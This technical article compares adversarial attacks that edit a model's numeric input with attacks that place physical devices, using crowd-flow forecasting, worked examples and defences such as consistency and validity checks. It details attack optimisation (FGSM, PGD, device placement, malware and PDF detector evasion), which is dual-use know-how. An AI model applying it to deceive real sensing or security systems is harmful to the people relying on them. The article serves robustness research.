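# Adversarial attacks through placed devices and through direct changes to a model's input: two threat models compared

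## Two attackers with the same knowledge and different access

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to its input, intended to make its answer wrong. Suppose a city forecasts crowding by counting the phones moving through its districts. One attacker has broken into the computer that holds the counts and can change any of them. Another can only carry a bag of phones around the city. Both have a full copy of the forecasting model and can work out which false counts would make it predict a crush at the central station. The first attacker enters those counts directly. The second has to find a way of walking, riding and waiting around the city that makes the counting system produce something close to them, and there may be no such way.

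The intruder is a direct-input attacker and works in what researchers call the digital setting. The phone carrier is a placed-device attacker and works in the physical setting, able only to put or move things where the system's sensors will detect them.

A model's input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels or the counts used in a crowd forecast. *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models* (Ali, Butt and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks on forecasting models whose input is a map of 32 by 32 cells, with one count for devices entering each cell and one for devices leaving it. Each half-hour is 2,048 numbers, and the model receives several half-hours at once. If $x$ is the whole list and $f$ is the model, then $f(x)$ is the forecast. The perturbation, $\delta$, is the difference between the input the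 model receives under attack and the input it would have received otherwise, so the attacked forecast is $f(x+\delta)$.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong output that the attacker chose in advance. For a camera that reads road signs, an untargeted attack succeeds if a stop sign is read as anything else, while a targeted attack might require it to be read as a speed limit. For a crowd forecast, the target $y_{\text{target}}$ is a whole map of future counts.

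### Changing the numbers directly

The standard targeted problem for a direct-input attacker is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-y_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad -\varepsilon\le\delta_i\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every entry } i.$$

The attacker changes each number in the input $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation bound, to bring the output as near as possible to the target. The allowed inputs form a box around $x$.

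The reasons for that bound have little to do with access, so it should not be read as a limit on the attacker's power. Someone who can raise a traffic count in a database by 5% can also raise it tenfold. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the bound by the precision of sensors. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards differences below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should ignore differences that small. In work on images, the bound also stands in for what a person would fail to notice.

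To solve the problem the attacker needs the gradient, which gives, for each input number, how fast the error changes when that number rises a little. Anyone who holds the weights can compute it with backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network. Goodfellow and his co-authors used it in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient at $x$, throws away its size, keeps only the sign for each entry, and moves every entry by the full $\varepsilon$:

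$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the model's error, $\theta$ its weights and $y$ the correct answer, so the formula changes the input in a direction that increases the error. For a targeted attack, $J$ becomes the distance to the target and the sign flips, because the attacker now wants to reduce $J$.

A linear model shows why such a crude step works. If the output is $w^\top x$, a perturbation changes it by $w^\top\delta$, the sum of each weight times each change. Every term is largest when $\delta_i=\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$, which is the FGSM perturbation. With $n$ entries and weights of average size $m$, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the length of the input even though the bound on each entry stays the same. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative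 contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

Much of the attack's strength comes from changing every input value at once, which an attacker who can only place devices, such as phones, usually cannot do.

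Deep networks are only roughly linear, and the gradient at $x$ is a reliable guide only near $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, deals with this by taking many small steps:

1. Start at a random point inside the box around the true input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
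3. Move every entry by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that the sign of the gradient gives.
4. If an entry has left the box, set it back to the nearest edge. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out. Then restart from other random points and keep the best result.

For the targeted problem one round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\lVert f(x^{t})-y_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\big)\Big),$$

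where $\Pi$ is the projection. An older variant, iterative FGSM, starts at $x$ itself and otherwise does much the same.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the box. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final errors clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist.

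### Placing devices in the world

The placed-device attacker solves a problem with different unknowns. Let $p$ be an arrangement of devices (how many, where, when, with what settings) and $P$ the collection of arrangements that the attacker can bring about. The sensors, together with whatever software turns their readings into numbers, convert the changed world into an input $T(p,c)$. The letter $c$ covers everything the attacker does not control, such as daylight or other people's phones. The problem is then

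$$\min_{p\in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\lVert f(T(p,c))-y_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_c$ means an average over those conditions. The model and the target have not changed. There is still a perturbation, $\delta=T(p,c)-T(\varnothing,c)$, where $\varnothing$ means no devices, but it now results from the arrangement and the attacker no longer picks it.

The feasible set is the set of all perturbations an attacker can produce. For the direct-input attacker, this set is the box, by assumption. For the placed-device attacker, it consists of the perturbations that appear in the sensor output as $p$ ranges over $P$, and it rarely has a simple shape.

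*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how few variables an attacker who places a device may have to optimise. It concerns cars that map the road from their own cameras. In one of its attacks, the attacker places a bright flashlight beside the road, keeps its intensity, beam angle and colour at standard values, and optimises only the three coordinates of its position. An attacker who could edit the surround-view images directly could optimise every pixel.

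Gradients remain useful if the attacker can simulate the sensor with differentiable formulas. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) uses PGD to optimise an acoustic attack that causes motion blur in a camera's picture. PGD adjusts the strength of the horizontal and vertical shaking and a phase offset. After each of 150 steps, it projects these values back into physically plausible ranges, so the projection limits the shaking and puts no bound on the pixels. Other attackers search without gradients. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes an attack with road markings that take their intended shape only from a particular viewpoint. The attacker tries a coarse grid of three geometric parameters, then refines the promising candidates with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials.

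The attacker averages over $c$ because an arrangement that works at noon from ten metres may fail at dusk from thirty. This averaging is called Expectation over Transformation. *R-PGA* (2026), a method for designing camouflage patterns that mislead object detectors, averages over camera angle, distance and lighting in a renderer, and treats the gap between rendered and real conditions as a separate problem. *AdvScene* (2026) reports that most studies of physical attacks give results for only a small number of viewpoints or distances. Because of this limited testing and the gap between rendered and real conditions, a good average in simulation is weaker evidence of real-world success than it looks.

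### Knowing, reading and writing

Both attackers in the city are white-box attackers, meaning that they know the model's architecture and weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines the term this way and treats the changes an attacker may make as a separate matter. It allows for an attacker who knows the model's internals but can intervene only in the physical world.

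Much of the literature distinguishes knowledge from access less carefully. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) sorts attackers into white-, gray- and black-box by their "capabilities/knowledge", as if the two were one quantity. *Divided We Fall* (2025) defines the attacker's knowledge as a level of access. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, describes access as a range from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place where its data originates. These hardly belong on one scale, because *Full AI Model Access* is about knowing the architecture and parameters, *Physical Environment Access* is about influencing data during collection, and a person can have either or both.

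Control engineers have distinguished knowledge from access more carefully. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks on networked control systems along three axes: the attacker's prior knowledge of the system, the channels the attacker can read, and the attacker's means of disruption. An eavesdropper can read channels but cannot disrupt anything. A replay attacker records sensor data and later feeds it back to the controller, which requires read and write access but no knowledge of the system. A covert attack, which leaves no trace in the measurements, requires full knowledge. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, keeps the same separation, since its usual adversary knows the whole system but can read and alter only some of its channels.

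The ability to read the input deserves more attention than it gets in work on adversarial examples. FGSM and PGD both start from $x$, the actual input. The intruder can look up this half-hour's counts. The phone carrier has the same weights and laptop but may have only last month's data. In that case, the carrier must choose an arrangement of phones that works tolerably well across many possible inputs.

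Ali and colleagues hold knowledge constant and vary access. In their digital white-box setting, the attacker hacks into the pipeline and edits the input, while in their physical white-box setting, an attacker with the same knowledge has to add devices at chosen places on the map. They call the physical setting more realistic, but that is an empirical claim and does not follow from the definitions. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a similar split in robotics. Its attacker has the weights of a stand-in for the robot's control model, as well as camera parameters and scene depth from a simulator, but optimises only the colours of a patch lying under an object.

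Google Brain organised a contest on adversarial examples in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the report on that contest, already classified attacks separately by the adversary's goal, knowledge of the model and way of feeding data in. It defines a digital attack as one in which the adversary chooses the specific numbers that enter the model. In a physical attack, the adversary puts objects before a camera or plays sounds to a microphone, and has less precise control because angle, distance and ambient light or noise alter what the sensor records. According to the report, most attacks in the literature at the time were white-box and digital. Its example of a digital attack is an image file uploaded to a web service, so direct input does not always require a break-in.

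### The limits that physical access can add

"Less precise control" covers several different restrictions, and a given system may impose some of them and not others.

| Limit | Direct-input attacker | Placed-device attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Needs none | Has a device budget, the number of devices under control at one time |
| Reachable locations | Can change any entry | Can change only entries whose sensors the devices can affect |
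| Sign of the change | Up or down | Sometimes one direction only |
| Size per device | Any value up to $\varepsilon$ | Whatever one device produces |
| Timing | A new perturbation for each input, stored history included | Devices must be present when the sensor records, and take time to move |
| Losses on the way to the sensor | Usually none | Distance, angle, light and noise weaken or distort the signal |

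Crowd counting imposes most of these restrictions. An extra phone can only raise a count, so Ali and colleagues replace the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ with one from 0 to $\varepsilon$ in the physical setting. They also express the attacker's resources as a device budget, from 1,000 to 10,000 devices. They repeat a single perturbation in every time interval, since a changing one would force the attacker to keep moving phones or switching them on and off. The restriction to positive changes largely disappears with a camera, because a lamp can brighten pixels and black card can darken them.

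When the bound $\varepsilon$ limits the direct-input attacker, neither attacker's feasible set need contain the other's. The bound permits a slight change to every pixel, which no sticker can make, but a sticker can turn a few hundred pixels from white to black, which a small $\varepsilon$ forbids. Without the bound, the direct-input attacker can do everything the placed-device attacker can, because a person who can write any number can write whatever the devices would have caused. The mismatch also affects defences. Kurakin and colleagues warned that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them, tends to fit the particular set of changes used in training, and that a model trained against changes within such a bound may still fail when someone makes large changes to the background of a picture.

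## How a device budget limits an attack: a worked example

A model with four inputs is small enough to work out both attacks by hand. Let the inputs be scaled phone counts in four districts, and let the output be a crowding score for the central station:

$$f(x)=w^\top x,\qquad w=(4,-3,2,1).$$

The score rises steeply with the number of phones in district 1 and falls with the number in district 2, perhaps because people there are usually heading away. Both attackers know $w$ and want the score as high as possible. The placed-device attacker can't read the true counts, but doesn't need to here, because in a linear model the gain is $w^\top\delta$ whatever those counts are.

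The direct-input attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon=0.1$. For any such perturbation,

$$w^\top\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i\le\sum_i|w_i||\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=0.1\,(4+3+2+1)=1.0.$$

The FGSM perturbation, $(0.1,-0.1,0.1,0.1)$, gains exactly 1.0, so nothing within the bound does better.

Now give the placed-device attacker 20 devices, each of which adds 0.01 to one input. If $k_i$ of them go to input $i$, the gain is

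$$0.01\,(4k_1-3k_2+2k_3+k_4)\quad\text{with}\quad k_1+k_2+k_3+k_4\le 20.$$

Input 2 is useless to this attacker, because only lowering it would help and a device can only raise it. Each row below applies one kind of limit on its own, with the attacker otherwise free to choose which inputs to change.

| Limit | Best arrangement | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 devices, free choice of input | 20 on input 1 | 0.8 |
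| At most 0.1 added to any input | 10 on input 1, 10 on input 3 | 0.6 |
| Only inputs 3 and 4 reachable | 20 on input 3 | 0.4 |
| Each device on input 1 also raises input 2, and no other input is reachable | 20 on input 1 | 0.2 |

The cap of 0.1 might exist because the counting system discards implausible jumps. Ten devices each on inputs 1, 3 and 4 reach the cap and gain 0.7 in total, so a thirty-first device would not help. The direct-input attacker gains 0.3 more because it can also lower input 2.

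In the last row, a phone has to cross district 2 to reach district 1, and the system counts it in both. Each device then contributes $4-3=1$ instead of 4. If input 3 is also within reach, the attacker should place no devices on input 1, because a device on input 3 contributes 2. The best gain is then 0.4. Real crowd counts have similar links because, as Ali and colleagues point out, a device that flows into one cell must have flowed out of another nearby.

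The limits can also apply together. If the cap is in force and the attacker can reach only inputs 3 and 4, the attacker's best option is to place ten devices on each, for a gain of 0.3.

### Why neither feasible set contains the other

Suppose the cap is removed, the attacker can again choose any input, and the budget rises to 30 devices. Placing all 30 on input 1 produces the perturbation $(0.3,0,0,0)$, which gains $4\times0.3=1.2$, more than the direct-input attacker's 1.0.

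As with stickers and small changes to pixels, neither feasible set contains the other. No arrangement of devices can produce $(0.1,-0.1,0.1,0.1)$, because it lowers input 2. Devices can produce $(0.3,0,0,0)$, but it exceeds the bound $\varepsilon=0.1$ on direct changes.

Suppose the city closes the station when the score rises by more than 1.1. An engineer can prove a safety guarantee that no perturbation within $\varepsilon=0.1$ closes it, but 30 phones in district 1 still will. The engineer could enlarge the bound to $\varepsilon=0.3$, which covers every arrangement of 30 devices, but the model would then have to withstand a gain of 3.0, two and a half times what the devices can achieve. The smaller bound suffices if the system enforces a cap of 0.1 per input, because every arrangement of devices then stays within $\varepsilon=0.1$.

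In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) raises the same objection to research on road sensors. A person who controls a sensor can set its reading to anything the hardware permits. Zhang would limit the attacker to false readings that are within the sensor's range and look coherent over time and across neighbouring roads.

### More inputs help the direct-input attacker

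The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the largest single change, while the device budget limits the sum of the changes. With $K$ devices that each add $a$, no cap and a free choice of input, the two best gains are

$$\text{direct input: }\ \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\qquad\qquad\text{devices: }\ K\,a\,\max_i w_i.$$

The direct-input attacker gains from every weight, while the placed-device attacker spends its whole budget on the best one. In the example, the two gains are equal at $K=1.0/(0.01\times4)=25$ devices, and the placed-device attacker gains more with 26 or more.

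If the four weights are repeated 100 times, the model has 400 inputs and the direct-input gain rises to 100. Twenty devices still gain 0.8, so the break-even budget becomes 2,500 devices. A real model with 400 inputs would probably have smaller weights, but that would not help the placed-device attacker. Dividing every weight by 100 returns the direct-input gain to 1.0 but also reduces the gain from 20 devices to 0.008.

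The number of devices an attacker needs also depends on how evenly the model spreads its weight across inputs. Weights of $(10,0,0,0)$ have the same total as the original four, so the direct-input gain is unchanged, but an attacker can match it with ten devices. With weights of 2.5 on every input, matching it takes 40 devices. A model that relies on one sensor is therefore much easier to attack with devices, and a test with small changes to every input would not reveal this.

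Limited reach also has a price when the attacker can push inputs in both directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies attacks confined to a subspace of the inputs, and cites an earlier result that the smallest successful perturbation grows like

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of input dimensions}}{\text{number of reachable dimensions}}},$$

where size means ordinary Euclidean length. By that rule an attacker who reaches 5 inputs out of 325 needs a change about eight times as large as one who reaches them all.

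The rule describes a typical subspace, but an attacker who chooses locations will look for a better one. In the four-input model, the rule predicts a factor of 1.4 for any two inputs. The true factor depends on how much of $w$ falls on the inputs the attacker can change. It is 1.1 for inputs 1 and 2, and 2.4 for inputs 3 and 4.

### Gradients as local weights

A neural network has no single list of weights that multiply its inputs. Near a given input, though, its gradient $g$ plays that part:

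$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i.$$

An attacker can therefore score a location by its gradient entry times the change a device makes there. This score is reliable only as far from $x$ as the linear approximation holds. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave very linearly, and that they do so because designers choose components that stay in a near-linear range to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by computing exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line between two inputs. It found significant non-linearity even for small perturbations, and more in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM still works, but its success is weak evidence that the gradient predicts the effect of a larger step.

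This is a bigger problem for the placed-device attacker, whose best plan in the linear model was to concentrate devices on one input. Suppose the response to input 1 flattens once the input has risen by 0.1. Placing twenty devices there now gains 0.4, half the amount calculated from the gradient, and the best plan is again to split them between inputs 1 and 3 for a gain of 0.6. The direct-input attacker is unaffected because they never move any input by more than 0.1. Saturation can also happen before the data reaches the model. Ali and colleagues divide each count by 1,000 and cap the result at 1, so an extra phone in a cell that already holds 1,000 has no effect.

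The gradient can also understate a location's effect. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. A location that feeds such a unit may have a gradient of zero at $x$ but still strongly affect the network's output once a device changes it enough.

### Choosing the locations

In a linear model without links between inputs, choosing locations means sorting the weights. In a network the value of one location depends on which others the attacker has taken, so in principle the attacker has to compare whole sets. One of Zhang's traffic networks has 325 sensors, of which the attacker corrupts 5. The number of possible choices is

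$$\binom{325}{5}=\frac{325\cdot324\cdot323\cdot322\cdot321}{120}\approx 29.3\text{ billion}.$$

If testing one set took a millisecond, testing them all would take about 339 days. With ten sensors there would be roughly $3\times10^{18}$ sets.

Attackers use two shortcuts to choose locations. Gradient ranking scores every location once and takes the top few. Greedy selection starts with the best single location, then repeatedly adds the one that most strengthens the attack. For 5 sensors out of 325, greedy selection needs $325+324+323+322+321=1{,}615$ tests.

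Ranking fails when good locations duplicate each other. Suppose sensors A and B stand on the same stretch of road. Using either one gains the attacker 0.5, and using both still gains only 0.5, but adding sensor C to either gains another 0.4. With two devices, an attacker who ranks the sensors picks A and B and gains 0.5, while one who selects greedily picks A and then C and gains 0.9.

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, found this failure in practice. A graph neural network treats its inputs as linked nodes and mixes each node's values with those of its neighbours. To first order, the damage from attacking a set of nodes is the sum of their separate scores, which justifies ranking them. They showed that, on average and under simplifying assumptions, a node's score depends only on how often short random walks along the links end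 there, so an attacker could compute it without the model's weights. Choosing nodes this way raised the model's loss, its measure of error, but the number of wrong answers soon stopped growing because the top nodes tended to influence the same neighbours.

Their correction is greedy. After choosing each node, the attacker rules out that node's immediate neighbours and any nodes the choice has probably already flipped. They tested it on networks of scientific papers linked by citations, where the attacker altered 1% of the papers but could not alter the best-connected ones. On the Citeseer network, one model's accuracy was 72.9% without an attack. Random choice and ranking each lowered it to 60.8%, and the greedy correction lowered it to 46.6%. On the Cora network, ranking did slightly worse than random choice.

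Greedy selection can miss locations that work only in combination. Suppose an attacker gains nothing from D or E alone but 1.0 from both together, because the model reacts only when both report a jam. Suppose also that F yields a gain of 0.1 alone and adds nothing to the others. The greedy attacker takes F first, finds that adding either D or E doesn't help, and ends with a gain of 0.1 instead of the possible 1.0.

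How common such combinations are decides whether greedy selection can be trusted. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, made the question precise. Under a simplifying assumption about the network's units, attacking a set $S$ of nodes flips the answer at node $j$ when

$$\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji}>\theta_j.$$

Here $B_{ji}$ is the influence of node $i$ on node $j$, and the threshold $\theta_j$ measures how hard node $j$ is to flip. Finding the set that flips the most nodes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the network grows.

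Greedy selection has a performance guarantee if the attacker does not know the thresholds and treats them as random, with smaller positive thresholds at least as likely as larger ones. The expected number of flipped nodes is then submodular, meaning that adding a node to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. A standard theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible expected number. The guarantee does not cover a white-box attacker, who can work out the actual thresholds, because with fixed thresholds two nodes may again achieve together what neither achieves alone. That attacker can still run candidate sets through the model and keep the best, but this does not make the search easy.

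These results show what can go wrong, but the problems may be less severe in a given network. On Zhang's traffic models, choosing the sensors with the most road connections usually worked at least as well as ranking them by gradients.

### The general theory of realisable attacks

The most developed theory of attacks limited to things that can exist comes from research on malicious software. A malware detector reads a list of features extracted from a program. The attacker cannot write that list directly and has to alter the program, which must still run and do its harm. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the world of programs the problem space and the world of numbers the feature space. Their framework has four kinds of constraint:

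- which changes the attacker can make;
- what the altered object must still do;
- whether it looks plausible to a person;
- whether the change survives any filtering before the model.

A phone carrier meets most of these too, for instance if the counting system drops phones that never move.

An attacker who aims for a perturbation $\delta^*$ usually gets $\delta^*+\eta$, where $\eta$ consists of side-effect features, the extra changes that come with using a real object. These changes do not follow the gradient, so they may help or hurt the attack. In the four-input model with linked districts, an attacker who wants $(0.2,0,0,0)$ also gets a side effect of $(0,0.2,0,0)$, which reduces the gain from 0.8 to 0.2.

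Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a realisable attack exists only if some successful perturbation satisfies the limits on the numbers that follow from the limits on the objects. They also prove that this condition is sufficient if the attacker can realise every perturbation those limits allow. The 30 phones closed the station although no perturbation within $\varepsilon=0.1$ could. This is consistent with the first condition, because the bound $\varepsilon$ did not come from any limit on the phones. An engineer who wants to rule out device attacks by ruling out perturbations has to derive the allowed perturbations from the devices.

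Often the attacker can control only some features exactly. By a corollary, the search can then be limited to those features. In the linked example, these are inputs 3 and 4, where devices have no side effects and 20 of them gain 0.4.

Pierazzi and colleagues also built an attack on an Android malware detector. They cut pieces of code out of harmless apps and inserted each into a minimal app to see which features it added. The attacker then sorted the pieces by their net effect on the detector's score, including side effects, and added them until the malicious app passed as harmless. This worked on every malicious app that the detector had originally caught, except where the code-analysis tool crashed. It worked equally well on a hardened detector that spreads its weights more evenly. As in the four-input model, more even weights meant that the attacker had to make more changes, but adding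 code is easy and the attacker had no tight budget. An attacker who has to buy and carry phones might give up sooner.

When the limits can be written as formulas, gradient methods can handle them directly. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error while the altered input satisfies a list of inequalities, $g(x+\delta)\le b$. The inequalities may be non-linear, and the method penalises violations more heavily the longer they persist. It can also find a single perturbation that works on many inputs, which would suit an attacker who cannot read the current input. But their attacker still edits features directly, and the inequalities make the result plausible without showing whether any set of devices could produce it.

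Researchers can test whether a defence against edited numbers also protects against real objects. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) did this with detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They retrained each detector on attacks to make it more robust, then attacked it with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real files and checks that the result is still harmful. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

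| Detector | No hardening | Retrained on edited features | Retrained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (reads file structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (reads file structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate (reads content and metadata) | 2% | 100% | 96% |

So robustness to edited numbers carried over fully for one detector and only partly for the other two. Tong and colleagues closed much of the gap by retraining on edited features while holding fixed the ones an attacker could not change without breaking the malware. SL2013 had only eight such features out of 6,087, and Hidost had seven out of 961. The two scores rose to 87% and 100%. This is encouraging for defenders who cannot simulate every arrangement of devices, because adding a few correct facts about what an attacker cannot alter may fix most of the flaws in a crude model of the attack. However, the evidence comes from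 one file format and one method of hardening.

Retraining on a real attack also had a weakness, which Tong and colleagues showed by testing detectors retrained to resist EvadeML against a different attack, MalGAN. MalGAN can only add features to a file, much as the phone carrier can only add phones. In most cases, the detectors retrained on EvadeML caught none of MalGAN's files, while those retrained on edited features, with the unchangeable features held fixed, caught them all.

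## Crowd-flow prediction attacked by editing its inputs

Ali and colleagues tested how an attacker like the intruder in the opening example could corrupt a realistic crowd forecast. They used TaxiBJ, a public dataset built from the GPS traces of taxis in Beijing. Each cell of its 32-by-32 grid is about a kilometre across. A cell's inflow and outflow are the numbers of devices that enter and leave it in each half hour. Each device counts as roughly one person, so the taxis stand in for the crowd.

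Because the model receives each count divided by 1,000 and capped at 1, a bound of $\varepsilon=0.01$ lets an attacker change a count by up to 10 devices, and $\varepsilon=0.1$ by up to 100. In the main tests, the model forecasts the map for the next half-hour from the latest six maps, which cover three hours and contain 12,288 numbers. The direct-input attacker may change all of these numbers, including those for half-hours that have already passed.

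Ali and colleagues trained three kinds of network on this task. The simplest, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), has units that each take a weighted sum of everything in the layer before, and its design doesn't encode which cells are neighbours. ST-ResNet treats the maps as images and slides small filters over them, combining each cell with those around it. T-GCN is a graph neural network that also tracks how values change over time. Like ST-ResNet, it is built to use patterns in space and time, but it has far fewer parameters. ST-ResNet usually made the best forecasts on unaltered data.

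Ali and colleagues gave all three networks the same input to compare them fairly. They therefore removed the part of the original ST-ResNet that reads data from previous days and weeks, which may have made the network easier to attack. An attacker who can falsify only new counts would have to start a week early to control all of the original version's input.

### What the adversarial loss measures

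Ali and colleagues score their targeted attacks by the adversarial loss, which is the squared distance between the attacked forecast and the target map, averaged over $N$ test inputs:

$$L^*=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_j+\delta_j)-y_{\text{target},j}\rVert^2 .$$

By this formula, a small loss means that the attacker nearly got the forecast they wanted. According to the sentence below the formula in the 2023 preprint, a smaller value indicates a more robust model, which contradicts the formula. That sentence is almost certainly a mistake, because the discussion of the direct-input results describes the models as vulnerable where the loss falls, as the formula implies.

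Anyone who relied on that mistaken sentence would rank the models backwards. The mistake may also have affected the paper's argument. Ali and colleagues report lower losses for attacks with physical devices than for direct-input attacks, and conclude that the physical attacks are harder. By the formula, however, lower losses mean that the attacks came closer to their targets. Ali and colleagues published the study in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in June 2024, and its abstract again describes physical attacks as extremely challenging.

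### Attacks on an undefended model

Ali and colleagues ran FGSM for one step, and iterative FGSM and PGD for 500 steps each, at five bounds from $\varepsilon=0.01$ to $\varepsilon=0.1$. All three networks were vulnerable. A larger bound generally brought the forecast closer to the target, and PGD was the strongest attack overall.

FGSM against the MLP was an exception, because its loss rose slightly as the bound grew. FGSM relies on a single gradient, which is less accurate over a longer step, so a larger bound can make the attack worse.

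ST-ResNet was the most vulnerable of the three networks to these attacks, and T-GCN was the most robust. Since ST-ResNet was also the most accurate on normal data, Ali and colleagues suggest that higher accuracy may come with lower robustness, as it often does in other networks. The evidence for this is weak because they compared only three networks, which also differ in size and structure.

Another experiment by Ali and colleagues suggests a different explanation. They set $\varepsilon=1$, which allows the attacker any input, and used PGD to try to make each network produce two invented target maps. PGD never fully succeeded. ST-ResNet came closest to the targets, while the MLP was furthest off and gave much the same forecast for both. They describe the networks as having limited expressiveness, which they attribute to training data in which most maps look alike.

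A high adversarial loss can therefore mean that a network resists manipulation, or only that it can hardly produce the target map. The second kind of network would be a poor choice for a city that wants warning of unusual crowds. Expressiveness does not explain the whole ranking, though, because T-GCN was more robust than the MLP, which was the least expressive network. When PGD fails, an input that produces the target may still exist, because 500 gradient steps can miss it.

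Ali and colleagues also varied the number of earlier maps in the input from 2 to 20, raising the number of inputs from 6,144 to 43,008. Repeating the inputs with the same weights made the direct-input attacker far stronger in the four-input model of the previous section, but in these experiments, at $\varepsilon=0.1$, a longer history usually weakened the attack slightly. They attribute this to the lower accuracy of networks trained on longer histories. It would also happen if training spread a similar total weight over more inputs, because the extra inputs would then not increase the attacker's gain.

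### Two checks on the input

CaV-detect, the defence that Ali and colleagues propose, examines only the forecasting model's input and rejects any input that fails a consistency check or a validity check. Neither check depends on the model, so a city could add the detector to a forecasting system without retraining the model.

The consistency check relies on the overlap between successive inputs. The map for 9:00 is the newest map in the input at 9:00 and reappears as history in later inputs, where it should be unchanged. The detector stores past inputs and adds up the absolute differences between copies of the same map. If the total is above zero, it rejects the input.

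Suppose a map has four cells, A, B, C and D, in a two-by-two square, and a model receives the two latest maps. The true inflow to cell B is 4 at 8:30, 5 at 9:00 and 6 at 9:30. The model multiplies B's newest inflow by 3 and the one before it by $-1$. The attacker wants a high forecast and may change each count by 1. For every forecast, the best attack raises the newest count and lowers the older one.

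| Time of forecast | Inflow given for 8:30 | Inflow given for 9:00 | Inflow given for 9:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 3 | 6 | – |
| 9:30 | – | 4 | 7 |

Each forecast rises by $3+1=4$. But the inflow for 9:00 has changed from 6 to 4 between the two inputs, so the inconsistency score is 2 and the detector rejects the second input. FGSM and PGD have this problem because they compute a new perturbation for each forecast without accounting for the false counts they used before.

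The validity check compares neighbouring cells within one half-hour. A device that enters a cell must have left another cell nearby, so the inflow to a cell $c$ cannot exceed the total outflow of its neighbours. The same holds with the directions exchanged:

$$\text{in}(c)\le\sum_{d\in A(c)}\text{out}(d),\qquad \text{out}(c)\le\sum_{d\in A(c)}\text{in}(d).$$

Here $A(c)$ contains the cells up to two rows and two columns away from $c$, so a cell in the middle of the city has 24 neighbours. On the two-by-two map, all the cells are neighbours. Suppose that in one half-hour three devices move from A to B, two from C to B, one from B to D and two from D to A.

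| Cell | Inflow | Total outflow of the others | Outflow | Total inflow of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The map is valid because every inflow and outflow is at most the number to its right. If an attacker raises only B's inflow, from 5 to 8, the map becomes invalid, because only 7 devices left the other cells.

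An inflow of 7 would pass, although it is also impossible on a closed map, because the four cells would have 10 arrivals and only 8 departures. The check misses this because it tests each cell separately, so it can count one departure towards arrivals in several cells. The check is strict mainly where few devices move. In a busy district, if each of 24 neighbours loses 50 devices in a half-hour, an inflow of 1,200 would pass in the cell they surround, which is more than the model's scale can represent.

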